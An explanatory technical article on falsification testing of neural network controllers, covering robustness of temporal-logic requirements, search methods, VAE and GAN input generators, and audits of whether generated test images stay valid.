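# Falsifying neural network controllers with learned input generators

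## How falsification works, and where an input generator enters

Falsification is a method for testing automated systems in simulation. An engineer states a requirement, such as that an aircraft stays within ten metres of the centreline while it taxis, and a program searches for conditions under which a simulated run violates it. Such conditions are called a counter-example. Engineers use falsification on cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft, engines and medical devices, in which software controls a physical process over time.

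Falsification has become more important because trained neural networks now perform part of the control. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, describe how such networks learn their behaviour from demonstrations or from repeated trial and error. Neither kind of training guarantees anything about rare situations. Formal verification can prove mathematically that no violation exists, but it needs a tractable model of the system. This is possible with small networks, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large, according to Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Falsification needs only a simulator that accepts inputs and returns the resulting behaviour. One violating run demonstrates a fault in the simulated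 system, but a search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists.

Falsification is harder when the controller takes in camera images or the movements of other road users. Nearly all the pixel patterns a search program could try would never appear in a real camera image. An input generator, a second neural network trained to produce data resembling a given collection, can keep the search close to realistic inputs.

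### The closed loop

A controller is the component that turns observations into actions. In a closed loop it runs together with the physical system, so that each action changes the next observation. Write $s_t$ for the state of the physical system at step $t$ (position, speed, heading), $w_t$ for outside influences such as wind or glare, $o_t$ for the observation and $a_t$ for the action. Then

$$o_t = h(s_t, w_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t),$$

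where $h$ is the sensor, $\pi$ the controller and $f$ the physics. On a taxiing aircraft the camera delivers a picture, the network turns it into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the next picture comes from the new position.

A small steering error may disappear at the next step, because the new picture shows the displacement and the network corrects for it, or it may grow if the network errs in the same direction on the new picture. Testing the network by itself can't show which will happen, so Elimelech and colleagues consider checks on isolated networks inadequate when the requirement concerns the whole system.

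### Requirements as numbers

Most work on falsification writes requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about signals over time. The simplest statements compare a quantity with a threshold and have the form $h(y(t)) \geq 0$, where $y$ is the recorded output of a run and $h$ here is any function of it. "Not", "and" and "or" combine these statements, and two operators specify when they must hold. "Always", written $\Box_{[a,b]}$, requires a statement to hold at every moment between $a$ and $b$. "Eventually", written $\Diamond_{[a,b]}$, requires it to hold for at least one moment in that interval.

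A formula of this kind is true or false of a run, which gives a search program little to go on, since every passing run looks the same. Robustness replaces the verdict with a margin. It is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when the run violates it, and its size expresses by how much. The rules follow the structure of the formula:

$$\rho(h \geq 0,\, y,\, t) = h(y(t))$$

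$$\rho(\neg\varphi,\, y,\, t) = -\rho(\varphi,\, y,\, t)$$

$$\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2,\, y,\, t) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1, y, t),\ \rho(\varphi_2, y, t)\big)$$

$$\rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi,\, y,\, t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,\, y,\, t')$$

$$\rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi,\, y,\, t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,\, y,\, t')$$

"Always" takes the minimum because a single bad moment breaks it, and "eventually" takes the maximum because a single good moment suffices. (In continuous time an infimum and a supremum replace the two.)

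Take the requirement that the position $p$ always satisfies $|p| \leq 10$, over five steps. The margin at each step is $10 - |p|$.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, run A | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9.5 | 7 | |
| Margin, run A | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Position, run B | 2 | 6 | 9 | 10.4 | 11 | |
| Margin, run B | 8 | 4 | 1 | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |

Run A passes by half a metre and run B fails by a metre. If the requirement is instead that $|p| \leq 1$ eventually holds, both runs score −1, because each comes closest to the centre at its first step and misses by one metre there. In each case, a single moment determines the robustness score. For run A under the original requirement, that moment is step 4, and small changes at the other steps don't affect the score. Several search methods use this critical time.

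Real requirements nest the operators. The annual ARCH-COMP competition for falsification tools includes a neural network that controls a levitating magnet. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives its requirement. Whenever the magnet's position differs from the reference by more than a tolerance, a period of at least one second in which the position stays within the tolerance must begin within the next two seconds. The tolerance is 0.005 plus 3 per cent of the reference, so it is 0.065 for a reference of 2. The requirement has an "always" inside an "eventually" inside another "always", so its robustness is a minimum over maxima over minima.

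The minima and maxima in this construction put kinks in the robustness function, so it has no derivative at many points. Corso and colleagues add that variables with large numerical values can dominate the result. For example, if a requirement covers both engine speed and road speed, the minimum compares a margin of 200 revolutions per minute with a margin of 3 miles per hour without regard to units. Quantities that jump, such as the selected gear, make the robustness flat over wide regions, which leaves the search without a direction to follow.

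### The search problem

Let $x$ stand for everything that the search may choose, namely the initial state and the input signal over time, and let $M(x)$ be the output of the simulated closed loop. Falsification of a requirement $\varphi$ becomes

$$\min_{x}\ \rho(\varphi,\, M(x),\, 0),$$

and the search can stop as soon as it meets a value below zero.

The problem has infinitely many unknowns because a signal takes a value at every instant. Tools therefore describe each signal by a few control points and fill in the rest by a fixed rule, either holding the value constant until the next point or drawing a curve between points. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through a standard case, a simulated car with automatic transmission whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. Over a run of 50 seconds, seven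 control points set the throttle, each between 0 and 100, and three set the brake, each between 0 and 325, so an input is a list of ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the first 20 seconds, a robustness of about 0.4. With full throttle at all seven points, it reaches 120.2, which is a counter-example with a robustness of about −0.2.

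More control points allow finer signals, but the space to search grows exponentially with the length of the input. The choice of parameterisation also determines which signals the search can try. In one of the two formats of the 2026 competition, the reference for the levitating magnet consists of exactly three constant segments with values between 1 and 3, so no optimiser working in that format can find a fault that appears only after four changes of reference. A parameterisation of this kind is already a small hand-made generator. It turns a short vector into a complete signal, using a rule based on somebody's idea of a reasonable input.

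Nobody can write that rule down for camera-driven controllers. A 64-by-64-pixel greyscale picture contains 4,096 brightness values, and a run of fifty pictures contains 204,800. Elimelech and colleagues also point out that a realistic sensor signal depends at every moment on the state of the system, so a tester cannot draw a valid one without simulating the run that produces it. They observe that published studies of autonomous systems have mostly used simple inputs that can vary freely, such as the position of a leading car, the direction of the wind or a patient's blood glucose.

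### Families of search

The simplest method draws inputs at random, without using earlier results. Unlike more sophisticated searches, it supports a statistical statement about the failure probability. If the true failure probability is at least $p_0$, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of $N$ inputs all passing, when drawn independently from the distribution met in use, is at most $2e^{-2Np_0^2}$. For $p_0$ of one per cent, bringing this limit down to five per cent takes about 18,400 runs. Global optimisers use earlier results to choose new inputs. Simulated annealing picks a random neighbour $x'$ of the current input $x$. It always moves to $x'$ if the value improves, and otherwise moves with probability $\exp(-\beta(\rho(x') - \rho(x)))$, which allows it to escape a local minimum. A larger $\beta$ makes it accept worse values less often. Evolutionary methods keep a population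 of inputs, combine the best and mutate the results. For neural controllers, *FalsifAI* (2023) adds information from inside the network. It defines eight measures of how thoroughly the tests have exercised the neurons over time, such as whether a neuron has stayed active for a given duration, and gives priority to inputs that raise this coverage.

Bayesian optimisation suits simulations that take minutes or hours. After each run, it fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the robustness values so far. The model predicts the robustness of every untested input, with an uncertainty, and the next run tests an input where a low value is likely or the uncertainty is large. The method can also handle randomness in the simulator. However, Elimelech and colleagues note that composite requirements can break the smoothness that a Gaussian process assumes, and that performance may then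 drop considerably. The method also usually works best with at most a few tens of parameters, which rules out raw pixels.

Reinforcement learning builds the input during the run. An agent observes the system's output, picks the input for the next interval and collects a reward. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the reward at each step to $e^{-\rho} - 1$, where $\rho$ is the margin at that step. In run B above, the last step would earn about 1.72 and the first almost −1. The exponential lets the worst step dominate the sum, so a high total reward roughly corresponds to a low minimum margin, which is the robustness of an "always" requirement. On the automatic transmission, they compared two learning algorithms with simulated annealing and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a sampling distribution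 to the best inputs. Each algorithm had 20 attempts of at most 200 runs. On a plain speed limit, one learner (a double deep Q-network) succeeded in all 20 attempts and the other in 65 per cent, while both older methods failed every time. On a requirement about gear changes, cross-entropy succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts and the Q-network in only 10 per cent, partly because the Q-network tended to choose extreme inputs. Each figure comes from the time step that suited the algorithm best, so an engineer who doesn't know the best time step should expect somewhat lower success rates. A more recent tool, CRLFal, which was new to the 2026 competition, rewards its agent for behaviour that contributes causally to a violation instead of using the bare robustness value.

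If the simulator provides more than its outputs, a search can follow gradients through the whole loop, including the network controller. In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) use the critical time $t_*$ to avoid the points where the robustness function is not differentiable. They take the point $b$ in the relevant critical set whose distance from the trajectory at $t_*$ equals the size of the robustness, and minimise the smooth function $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s(t_*) - b \rVert^2$. Starting at the end of the run with $\lambda(t_*) = s(t_*) - b$, they solve $\dot\lambda = -A(t)^{\top}\lambda$ backwards in time, then move the input in the direction $-B(t)^{\top}\lambda(t)$ and the initial state in the direction $-\lambda(0)$. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are linear approximations of the whole loop along the current run, and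 common engineering software can supply them without access to the network's weights. Because each step is local, Yaghoubi and Fainekos combine the method with random restarts or simulated annealing. They tested two systems whose networks imitated conventional controllers, and report that the gradient search found violations where black-box methods failed. The method requires smooth activation functions, so it would have to be extended to cover the widely used rectified linear unit.

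Surrogate methods replace the slow simulator with a fast approximation. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, record many runs and train a neural network to predict the state at any time from the initial state and the input signal. They can then use standard adversarial attacks, originally devised against image classifiers, to search the network for violations. The program checks each candidate on the original simulator, and if the violation does not recur, it excludes that candidate and attacks again. A decision tree can replace the network and needs less computation. These methods depend heavily on the surrogate's accuracy near the fault, where random runs may provide little data. They have still done well in competition. In Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' comparison based on the 2025 results, FReaK, which fits a linear model in transformed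 coordinates, was the best competition tool on 20 of 21 requirements. It did not enter in 2026. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) also uses a surrogate, computing inputs by optimal control on a learned model of the dynamics.

Planning methods come from robotics, where they find paths for arms with many joints. Applied to falsification, they treat disturbances as steering commands and grow a tree of partial runs from the initial state, looking for a branch that reaches a failure. Branches share their beginnings, which saves simulation. The standard form assumes that the tester can inject a disturbance at every step, so it fits poorly when the test is a whole scene with obstacles. Elimelech and colleagues instead search over whole environments. Each node of their tree holds a complete environment and the system's run in it.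 Each branch makes a local change to the environment, and the simulator then recomputes only the affected part of the run. The simulator also renders the sensor data, so the observations always agree with the state, but the images are only as realistic as the renderer can make them. On a simulated car with a neural controller for avoiding obstacles, they report better results than with the alternatives.

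The newest input generators are language models. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give a model the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten inputs tried, each with its robustness, sampled output and critical time. The model replies with one new list of numbers, the simulator runs it, and the result is added to the prompt. With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, this procedure ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 competition tools, although it had at most 100 runs per attempt and they had 1,500. On six requirements, its first input caused a violation in all ten attempts. Names account for part of the success. On the speed limit for the automatic transmission, a smaller model needed 25.2 runs on average when the prompt listed the inputs by number, and 1.4 when it included the requirement and words such as "throttle" and "brake".

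Results on neural controllers were much more mixed. On the levitating magnet, the method succeeded in one attempt out of ten, after 97 runs, while uniform random sampling succeeded in all ten, after 38.6 runs on average. Neither method found a violation for a variant of that requirement that is harder to violate, or for a steam condenser with a recurrent network. The method violated a third requirement for the magnet with its first input every time, but the smaller model did so even without any names in the prompt, so an understanding of magnets is unlikely to be the reason. The benchmarks are also public and well known, so a language model may have been trained on them. For a controller that reads images, the input would be a list of pixel values, which would have none of the meaning that helped with throttle and brake.

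### Two kinds of input generator

All seven families work on short lists of numbers, or on scenes that a simulator turns into sensor data. An input generator uses a short list of numbers to represent data that are hard to describe by hand. It learns from recorded examples to map a vector $z$ from a low-dimensional latent space to a complete input $G(z)$. Most work on learned generators in falsification builds on two designs.

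Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in 2013. It consists of two networks that learn together. The encoder takes a training input $x$ and returns a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$ for each latent coordinate. The program draws $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$ with standard normal noise $\varepsilon_j$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$. Training minimises

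$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[-\log p(x|z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big).$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over latent vectors and $p(x|z)$ is the decoder's distribution over inputs. The first term penalises poor reconstruction; for images it is commonly the squared difference between original and rebuilt pixels. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution differs from a standard normal and equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_j^2)$, which is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. Without this term the encoder could scatter its codes far apart, and a vector from the gaps between them would decode to nonsense. After training, the decoder alone serves as the generator, producing an input from a $z$ drawn from the standard normal distribution.

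VAEs tend to produce blurry images. The second term pushes the codes of different images together until they overlap, so the decoder has to produce a single picture for a $z$ shared by several originals. Suppose that a pixel is white (1) in half of those originals and black (0) in the other half, because a painted line runs slightly further to the left in some of them. The decoder's average squared error is 0.5 if it outputs either white or black, but 0.25 if it outputs mid-grey. Minimizing the error therefore favours mid-grey, which blurs the edge of the line. A controller that steers by the edges of painted lines may fail on the blurred line even though it drives well on the real one.

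Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published the generative adversarial network (GAN) in 2014. It has no encoder and compares no picture with a particular original. A generator $G$ turns random vectors into inputs, a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an input is real, and the two train against each other on

$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim N(0,I)}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big].$$

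The discriminator is trained to score real inputs near 1 and generated ones near 0, while the generator is trained to raise the scores of its outputs. In practice the generator usually maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$, because this gives stronger gradients early on, when the discriminator scores nearly all generated inputs close to 0. Blurry images are easy to recognise as fakes, so this training favours sharp ones.

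The characteristic fault of a GAN is that it leaves out whole kinds of input. The generator's loss is evaluated only on what the generator produces, so no term directly penalizes it for the kinds it never makes. Suppose a data set has 90 per cent daytime and 10 per cent night-time pictures, and a generator reproduces the daytime pictures perfectly but makes no others. The best possible discriminator outputs the ratio of the real density to the sum of both densities. For a daytime picture that is $0.9/(0.9+1)$, or about 0.47, compared with 0.5 for a flawless generator. The full objective is −1.314, and its ideal value is −1.386. Differences this small can easily be lost in the noise of training, because both networks keep changing. This omission is called mode collapse, and in severe cases a generator returns nearly the same picture for every $z$.

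A VAE is less prone to this fault. Its loss is an upper bound on $-\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability density that the model assigns to a training example, and $-\log p(x)$ grows without limit as the density approaches zero. Ignoring the night-time pictures would make the loss very large, so the VAE learns to cover all of the data, along with some of the empty space in between. Researchers evaluate generative models by precision and recall. In falsification, precision corresponds to realism, which is how closely the generated inputs resemble real ones, and recall corresponds to coverage, which is how much of the real variety the generator can produce. The two training losses tend to cause blur and omission, though later designs of both kinds of model have reduced these problems.

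### Searching over latent vectors

With a trained generator in hand, the falsification problem changes in one place. The search no longer varies the raw input $x$. It varies the latent vector:

$$\min_{z}\ \rho(\varphi,\, M(G(z)),\, 0).$$

The procedure first trains $G$ on recorded inputs and freezes it. The optimiser then picks a vector $z$, the generator turns it into an input, the closed loop runs, and the monitor computes the robustness and returns it to the optimiser. This repeats until the robustness drops below zero or the budget runs out. Because $M(G(z))$ is a function from a short vector to a run, annealing, Bayesian optimisation and the other search methods apply unchanged. For a picture of 4,096 pixels, the search may involve only a few dozen unknowns or fewer. Gradient methods also carry over, because the generator is itself differentiable and the chain rule extends the derivative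 from the input back to $z$.

What $G(z)$ represents depends on the system under test. It can be a single picture for a network that processes one picture at a time. It can also describe the scene at the start of a run, with the simulator handling the rest. When the generator replaces the camera in a closed loop, it needs the current state as a second argument, so the observation becomes $o_t = G(z_t, s_t)$. The state determines what the picture must show, such as the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and $z_t$ determines what may vary, such as light, shadows and wear on the paint. This answers the objection that nobody can sample a sensor stream freely, provided that the generated pictures actually match the state.

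The search also needs limits in latent space. During training, a GAN's generator receives vectors from a standard normal distribution, and in $d$ dimensions most of these lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin. An optimiser without bounds can move far beyond that distance, where the generator has had no training and may produce images as strange as pixel noise. Testers can confine $z$ to a box or a ball, or add a penalty such as $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$ to the robustness. This penalty resembles the older cost functions that Corso and colleagues describe, which subtract a multiple of the input's likelihood, $\rho(x) - \lambda\, p(x)$, so that the search favours more likely failures. Those functions work for gusts of wind, for which engineers have probability models, but nobody has a formula for the probability of a photograph. The normal distribution over $z$ is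 a rough substitute, because a generator may map a large region of latent space to almost identical pictures and a tiny region to a great variety, which makes the density of $z$ a poor estimate of the density of the picture.

Some test generators instead train a GAN on robustness values, so that it learns to produce failing tests rather than realistic data. Diffusion models, which turn noise into data over many small steps, can be used to approximate the whole distribution of failures, weighting each by its likelihood. When $G$ is trained on ordinary data, its strengths and gaps carry over to the search. If it generates only daytime pictures, a controller that fails only at night will pass every test, regardless of which optimiser chooses $z$ or how many runs it gets.

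## Why unconstrained search finds implausible inputs, and whether they matter

A search that varies pixels directly can produce any image the camera's format allows, and it tends to end up with images that look like static. It is debatable whether a failure on such an image is a fault worth fixing.

### How the search leaves the data

A greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and plausible pictures fill almost none of it. Suppose each pixel of a plausible picture, given the pixels before it, could take half of all brightness values. This overestimates the range, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. Plausible pictures would then make up $2^{-4096}$ of the space, or about $10^{-1233}$.

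Signals over time have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose 50 values describe a gusting wind, and real wind never changes by more than a tenth of its range from one value to the next. Each value after the first must fall in a window that covers at most a fifth of the range, so plausible signals fill less than $0.2^{49}$ of the space, about $10^{-34}$. With three values, the share could be as high as 4 per cent, and random sampling would produce plausible signals fairly often. Tools that describe a signal by a few control points therefore suffer less from this problem.

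Training adjusts the controller's weights to reduce the average error over the training inputs, so it does little to determine what the controller does on inputs unlike them. The network still returns an output for any array of the right size. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast this with conventional software. A square-root function can reject a negative number, but a network that classifies animals will return the name of an animal for a photograph of a car. Similarly, a steering network returns an angle for a picture of static.

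The optimiser finds these regions because they offer the easiest way to lower the robustness. For small changes $\delta_i$ to the pixels, the steering angle changes by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is its sensitivity to pixel $i$. If no pixel may change by more than $\eta$, the angle changes most when $\delta_i = \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which moves it by $\eta \sum_i |g_i|$. With 4,096 pixels of brightness between 0 and 1, a sensitivity of 0.01 degrees for each, and $\eta = 0.02$ (about five of the 255 grey levels), the angle moves by 0.82 degrees. A change of the same size with random signs typically moves it by 0.013 degrees, because most of the contributions cancel.

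The effective pattern usually looks like faint static, since the signs of the sensitivities rarely follow the objects in the scene. Changes that could happen in reality, such as a moving shadow or a setting sun, correspond to few directions in the space. If 20 of the 4,096 directions are realistic and the gradient has equal components in all 4,096, only 0.5 per cent of its squared length lies along the realistic ones. The rest of the step moves the input away from the data, and the robustness value contains no term that penalizes this.

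Search methods that don't use gradients also find implausible inputs. Sampling pixels at random produces static from the start. An evolutionary search that begins with a photograph keeps the mutations that lower the robustness, and over many generations these small changes add up to an implausible image.

The search has more opportunities in a closed loop because it can alter every image in the run. If the network would correct an aircraft's drift at the next step, the search can add another faint pattern to cancel the correction. In the study described in the next section, an unconstrained search against a drone's network returned noise-like counter-examples of this kind.

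### Limits written by hand

One remedy needs no learning. An engineer writes down what a plausible input looks like and restricts the search to it. For signals this often works, because the inputs have physical meanings. A driver rarely presses both pedals at once, and a valve takes time to open. If such a rule has the form $g(x) \leq 0$, the simplest method adds a penalty to the objective:

$$\min_x\ \rho(\varphi,\, M(x),\, 0) + c\,\max(0,\, g(x)).$$

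The weight $c$ is hard to choose. Suppose a plausible input has a robustness of 0.4, and an implausible one, which exceeds the limit by 0.1, has a robustness of −5. The search will rank the implausible input as better unless $c$ is above 54. With a much larger weight, the penalty outweighs the robustness, and the search uses its runs to find inputs within the limit.

Equality constraints cause more trouble than inequality constraints. Inputs in which throttle times brake is always exactly zero have no volume in the input space, so random sampling almost never produces one. *Hybrid System Falsification Under (In)equality Constraints via Search Space Transformation* (Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo, 2020) lets the optimiser search an unconstrained space and maps each point to an input that satisfies the constraints. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Constrained Signal Spaces* (Barbot,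 Basset and colleagues, 2020) handles timing constraints. It describes the permitted signals with a timed automaton, a diagram of states with clocks, and samples from the signals the automaton allows. Such an automaton can express, for instance, that the driver brakes no sooner than half a second after releasing the throttle.

None of this transfers easily to images, because a single pixel has no meaning that a rule could refer to. A limit on the difference between neighbouring pixels would exclude static, but it would also exclude the sharp edge of a painted line and allow any smooth grey blur. Developers of test generators for image networks have tried other kinds of rules. DeepXplore, for example, lets the search change a picture only in certain ways, such as adjusting overall brightness, covering part of the picture with a small patch, or altering random squares. Several audits have measured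 how well such rules keep the pictures plausible.

### What the audits found

These audits concern image classifiers, which assign a single picture to a class. They involve no controller or closed loop, so they measure how inputs drift but not how that drift affects a vehicle.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, examined three generators: DeepXplore; DLFuzz, which adds slight noise to a picture; and DeepConcolic, which combines ordinary runs of the network with symbolic analysis. They tested four classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and four of house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN). DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 pictures per data set, while DeepConcolic started from one and ran for up to 12 hours.

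To judge whether the generated pictures were valid, Dola and colleagues trained a VAE on the classifier's training data. Its decoder returns a mean and a spread for every pixel, which give the probability of reproducing the original picture. A picture unlike the training data gets a low probability, and it counts as invalid if that probability is below a threshold. On average, 42 per cent of the generated pictures were invalid by this test. Every picture from DeepConcolic was invalid, and the share for DLFuzz ranged from under 1 to 46 per cent, depending on the classifier.

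The hand-written rules in DeepXplore did not consistently prevent invalid inputs. On the digits, more than 90 per cent of the pictures with a covering patch were invalid, compared with less than 1 per cent of those with altered squares. The results for brightness changes depended on the network under test, with 94 per cent of pictures invalid for one digit classifier, 63 per cent for another and under 1 per cent for the remaining two.

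Dola and colleagues also found that invalid tests can raise a common measure of thoroughness. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test, and all three generators try to increase it. In one small digit classifier, the first 100 valid pictures from DeepXplore covered 69 per cent of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 81 per cent. Across all networks, generators and four coverage measures, invalid pictures achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72 per cent of comparisons. This figure includes DeepConcolic, which produced no valid pictures, so its invalid ones automatically matched or exceeded them in every comparison. Excluding DeepConcolic lowers the share to about 59 per cent, which is still enough to make high coverage a poor sign of a good test set.

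They then added the VAE's probability to DeepXplore's objective, so that the gradient led towards probable pictures as well as errors. From 200 starting pictures, the combined search found 5.6 times as many valid failing tests on the digits and 1.6 times as many on the house numbers. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. However, they used the same VAE to guide the search and to check its results, so the gain might be different under an independent check.

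Riccio and Tonella had people judge whether generated inputs were valid, meaning that a person can confidently assign them a label from the task. Validity is a weaker condition than realism, since a badly doctored photograph of a dog is still recognisably a dog. Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each generator had to produce 100 misclassified pictures per digit task and 20 for ImageNet. Two people from a pool of 220 assessors judged each picture, and the percentages exclude pictures on which the two disagreed about validity.

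Three of the generators are new here. Sinvad perturbs latent vectors, Feature Perturbations alters the early layers of a GAN's generator, and DeepJanus redraws each digit as a set of curves and moves their control points. Each cell below gives the percentage of pictures that people found valid, followed by the percentage of those that still showed the original class.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
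|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not applicable |

The second number matters because a generator counts a picture as misclassified when the network's answer differs from the original class. If the generator has turned a 5 into a convincing 1 and the network answers "1", the test records a correct answer as an error. On the house numbers, 91 per cent of Sinvad's valid pictures had changed class in this way. The equivalent error for a controller would be a picture that no longer matches the vehicle's position, so that a steering command counted as wrong is correct for what the picture shows.

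DeepJanus uses a hand-built model of the input, an approach that suits only some kinds of images. Curves describe white digits on a black background very well but house numbers poorly, and Riccio and Tonella found no workable model of this kind for ImageNet. DLFuzz did well by staying very close to existing pictures, but as a result it may never reach a fault that requires a different scene.

### How far to trust an automatic validator

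Showing human assessors 50 pictures from each of a thousand simulated runs is impractical, so a practical test needs an automatic validator. Riccio and Tonella compared their assessors with two validators based on VAEs. The first, DAIV, was developed by Dola and colleagues. It uses a second data set known to be foreign to the task, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier, and sets its threshold at the value that best separates the two data sets. The second, SelfOracle, comes from research on self-driving cars and needs no foreign data. It measures a VAE's error in rebuilding each training picture, fits a gamma distribution to these errors, and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of ordinary pictures, here 0.01 per cent, would exceed it.

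On average the validators agreed with the assessors on 78 per cent of the pictures, which Riccio and Tonella consider a good match. But the assessors found 819 of the 914 pictures they agreed on valid, so a rule that accepted everything would have been right on 90 per cent of those. Of the 95 pictures that people rejected, DAIV caught 40 and SelfOracle 29. All of SelfOracle's correct rejections were among DeepJanus's house numbers, where it rejected 75 of 76 pictures, including 46 that people could read. It missed all 65 invalid pictures from the other sources.

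Both validators check how closely a picture resembles the training data, whereas people judge what it shows. A VAE trained only on digits with black backgrounds can therefore reject digits on a slightly grey background, although anyone can read them. Assessors found all 99 noisy digits from DLFuzz valid, but DAIV accepted only 40. The 42 per cent in the earlier audit is therefore probably higher than the share of pictures a person would reject. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every picture, even patchworks in which people recognised no object, because the training photographs are so varied that a VAE can rebuild almost any picture from their textures and edges.

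The verdict also depends on the generative model behind the validator. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, a network that predicts a picture pixel by pixel, the validator rejected every digit from DLFuzz but fewer of DeepXplore's pictures. They also avoided training the validator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, because earlier research had shown that a VAE trained on it can assign higher probability to house numbers than to the kind of picture it was trained on.

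### Learned generators under the same scrutiny

A generator trained on real data should avoid most images that look like static, but Sinvad's results show that it can still produce bad tests. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model under the same search procedure. A genetic algorithm varied the latent vectors to minimise the classifier's confidence in the right class minus its highest confidence in any other. It had 250 rounds and a population of 25, and started from 100 pictures per generator and task. Two of the 364 assessors judged each failing picture.

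The table shows how many usable tests each generator produced from its 100 starting pictures with the larger of two mutation sizes. A usable test is a misclassified picture that both assessors found valid and that kept its class.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| SVHN house numbers | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 | 23 | 46 |
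| ImageNet, pizza | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The diffusion model, a version of Stable Diffusion that Maryam and colleagues adapted to each task, did best on rich photographs and worst on plain digits. It was first trained on colour pictures, which may explain its trouble with the greyscale digits. It also took one to two seconds per picture, while the others took at most 21 milliseconds, a serious difference for a search that may generate thousands of pictures. The VAE's main weakness on ImageNet appeared before the search began, when the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 teddy bears and 25 of its pizzas.

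Maryam and colleagues confined each latent vector to the range seen in training, and their preliminary experiments indicated that validity depended on this limit. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad did poorly on ImageNet because it lacks such a limit. They point to Feature Perturbations, which keeps its values within the range seen in training and produced no invalid pictures on ImageNet. Within those limits, larger mutations found failures faster and did not clearly make the pictures worse.

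### Whether failures off the data distribution count

The case for dismissing them begins with what training is supposed to achieve. Dola and colleagues write the aim as

$$\Pr\big(N(x) = S(x)\ \big|\ x \in V\big) \geq 1 - \epsilon,$$

where $N(x)$ is the network's answer, $S(x)$ the correct one and $V$ the set of valid inputs. The condition after the bar excludes everything outside $V$, so a failure there contradicts no claim that the developers made. It does cost them time, because someone has to inspect every failing test, and Dola and colleagues warn that developers who wade through too many invalid ones may give up on the tools. Falsification adds a cost of its own. The search usually stops at the first violation, and if static causes that violation, a fault on an ordinary road may go unnoticed.

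Dola and colleagues suggest handling inputs outside $V$ with a detector in front of the network, which would reject anything that doesn't resemble the training data. Testers would then check the network only on plausible inputs, and the detector on a much wider range. Conventional programs similarly separate input checks from the main calculation.

The opposing argument is that $V$, in practice, means "similar to the recordings we happen to have". Those recordings come from particular places, seasons and weather, and a vehicle in use soon meets others. They also contain few examples of rare situations, which can be fatal. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.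 A test that treats whatever the developers did not anticipate as a false alarm would miss this kind of accident.

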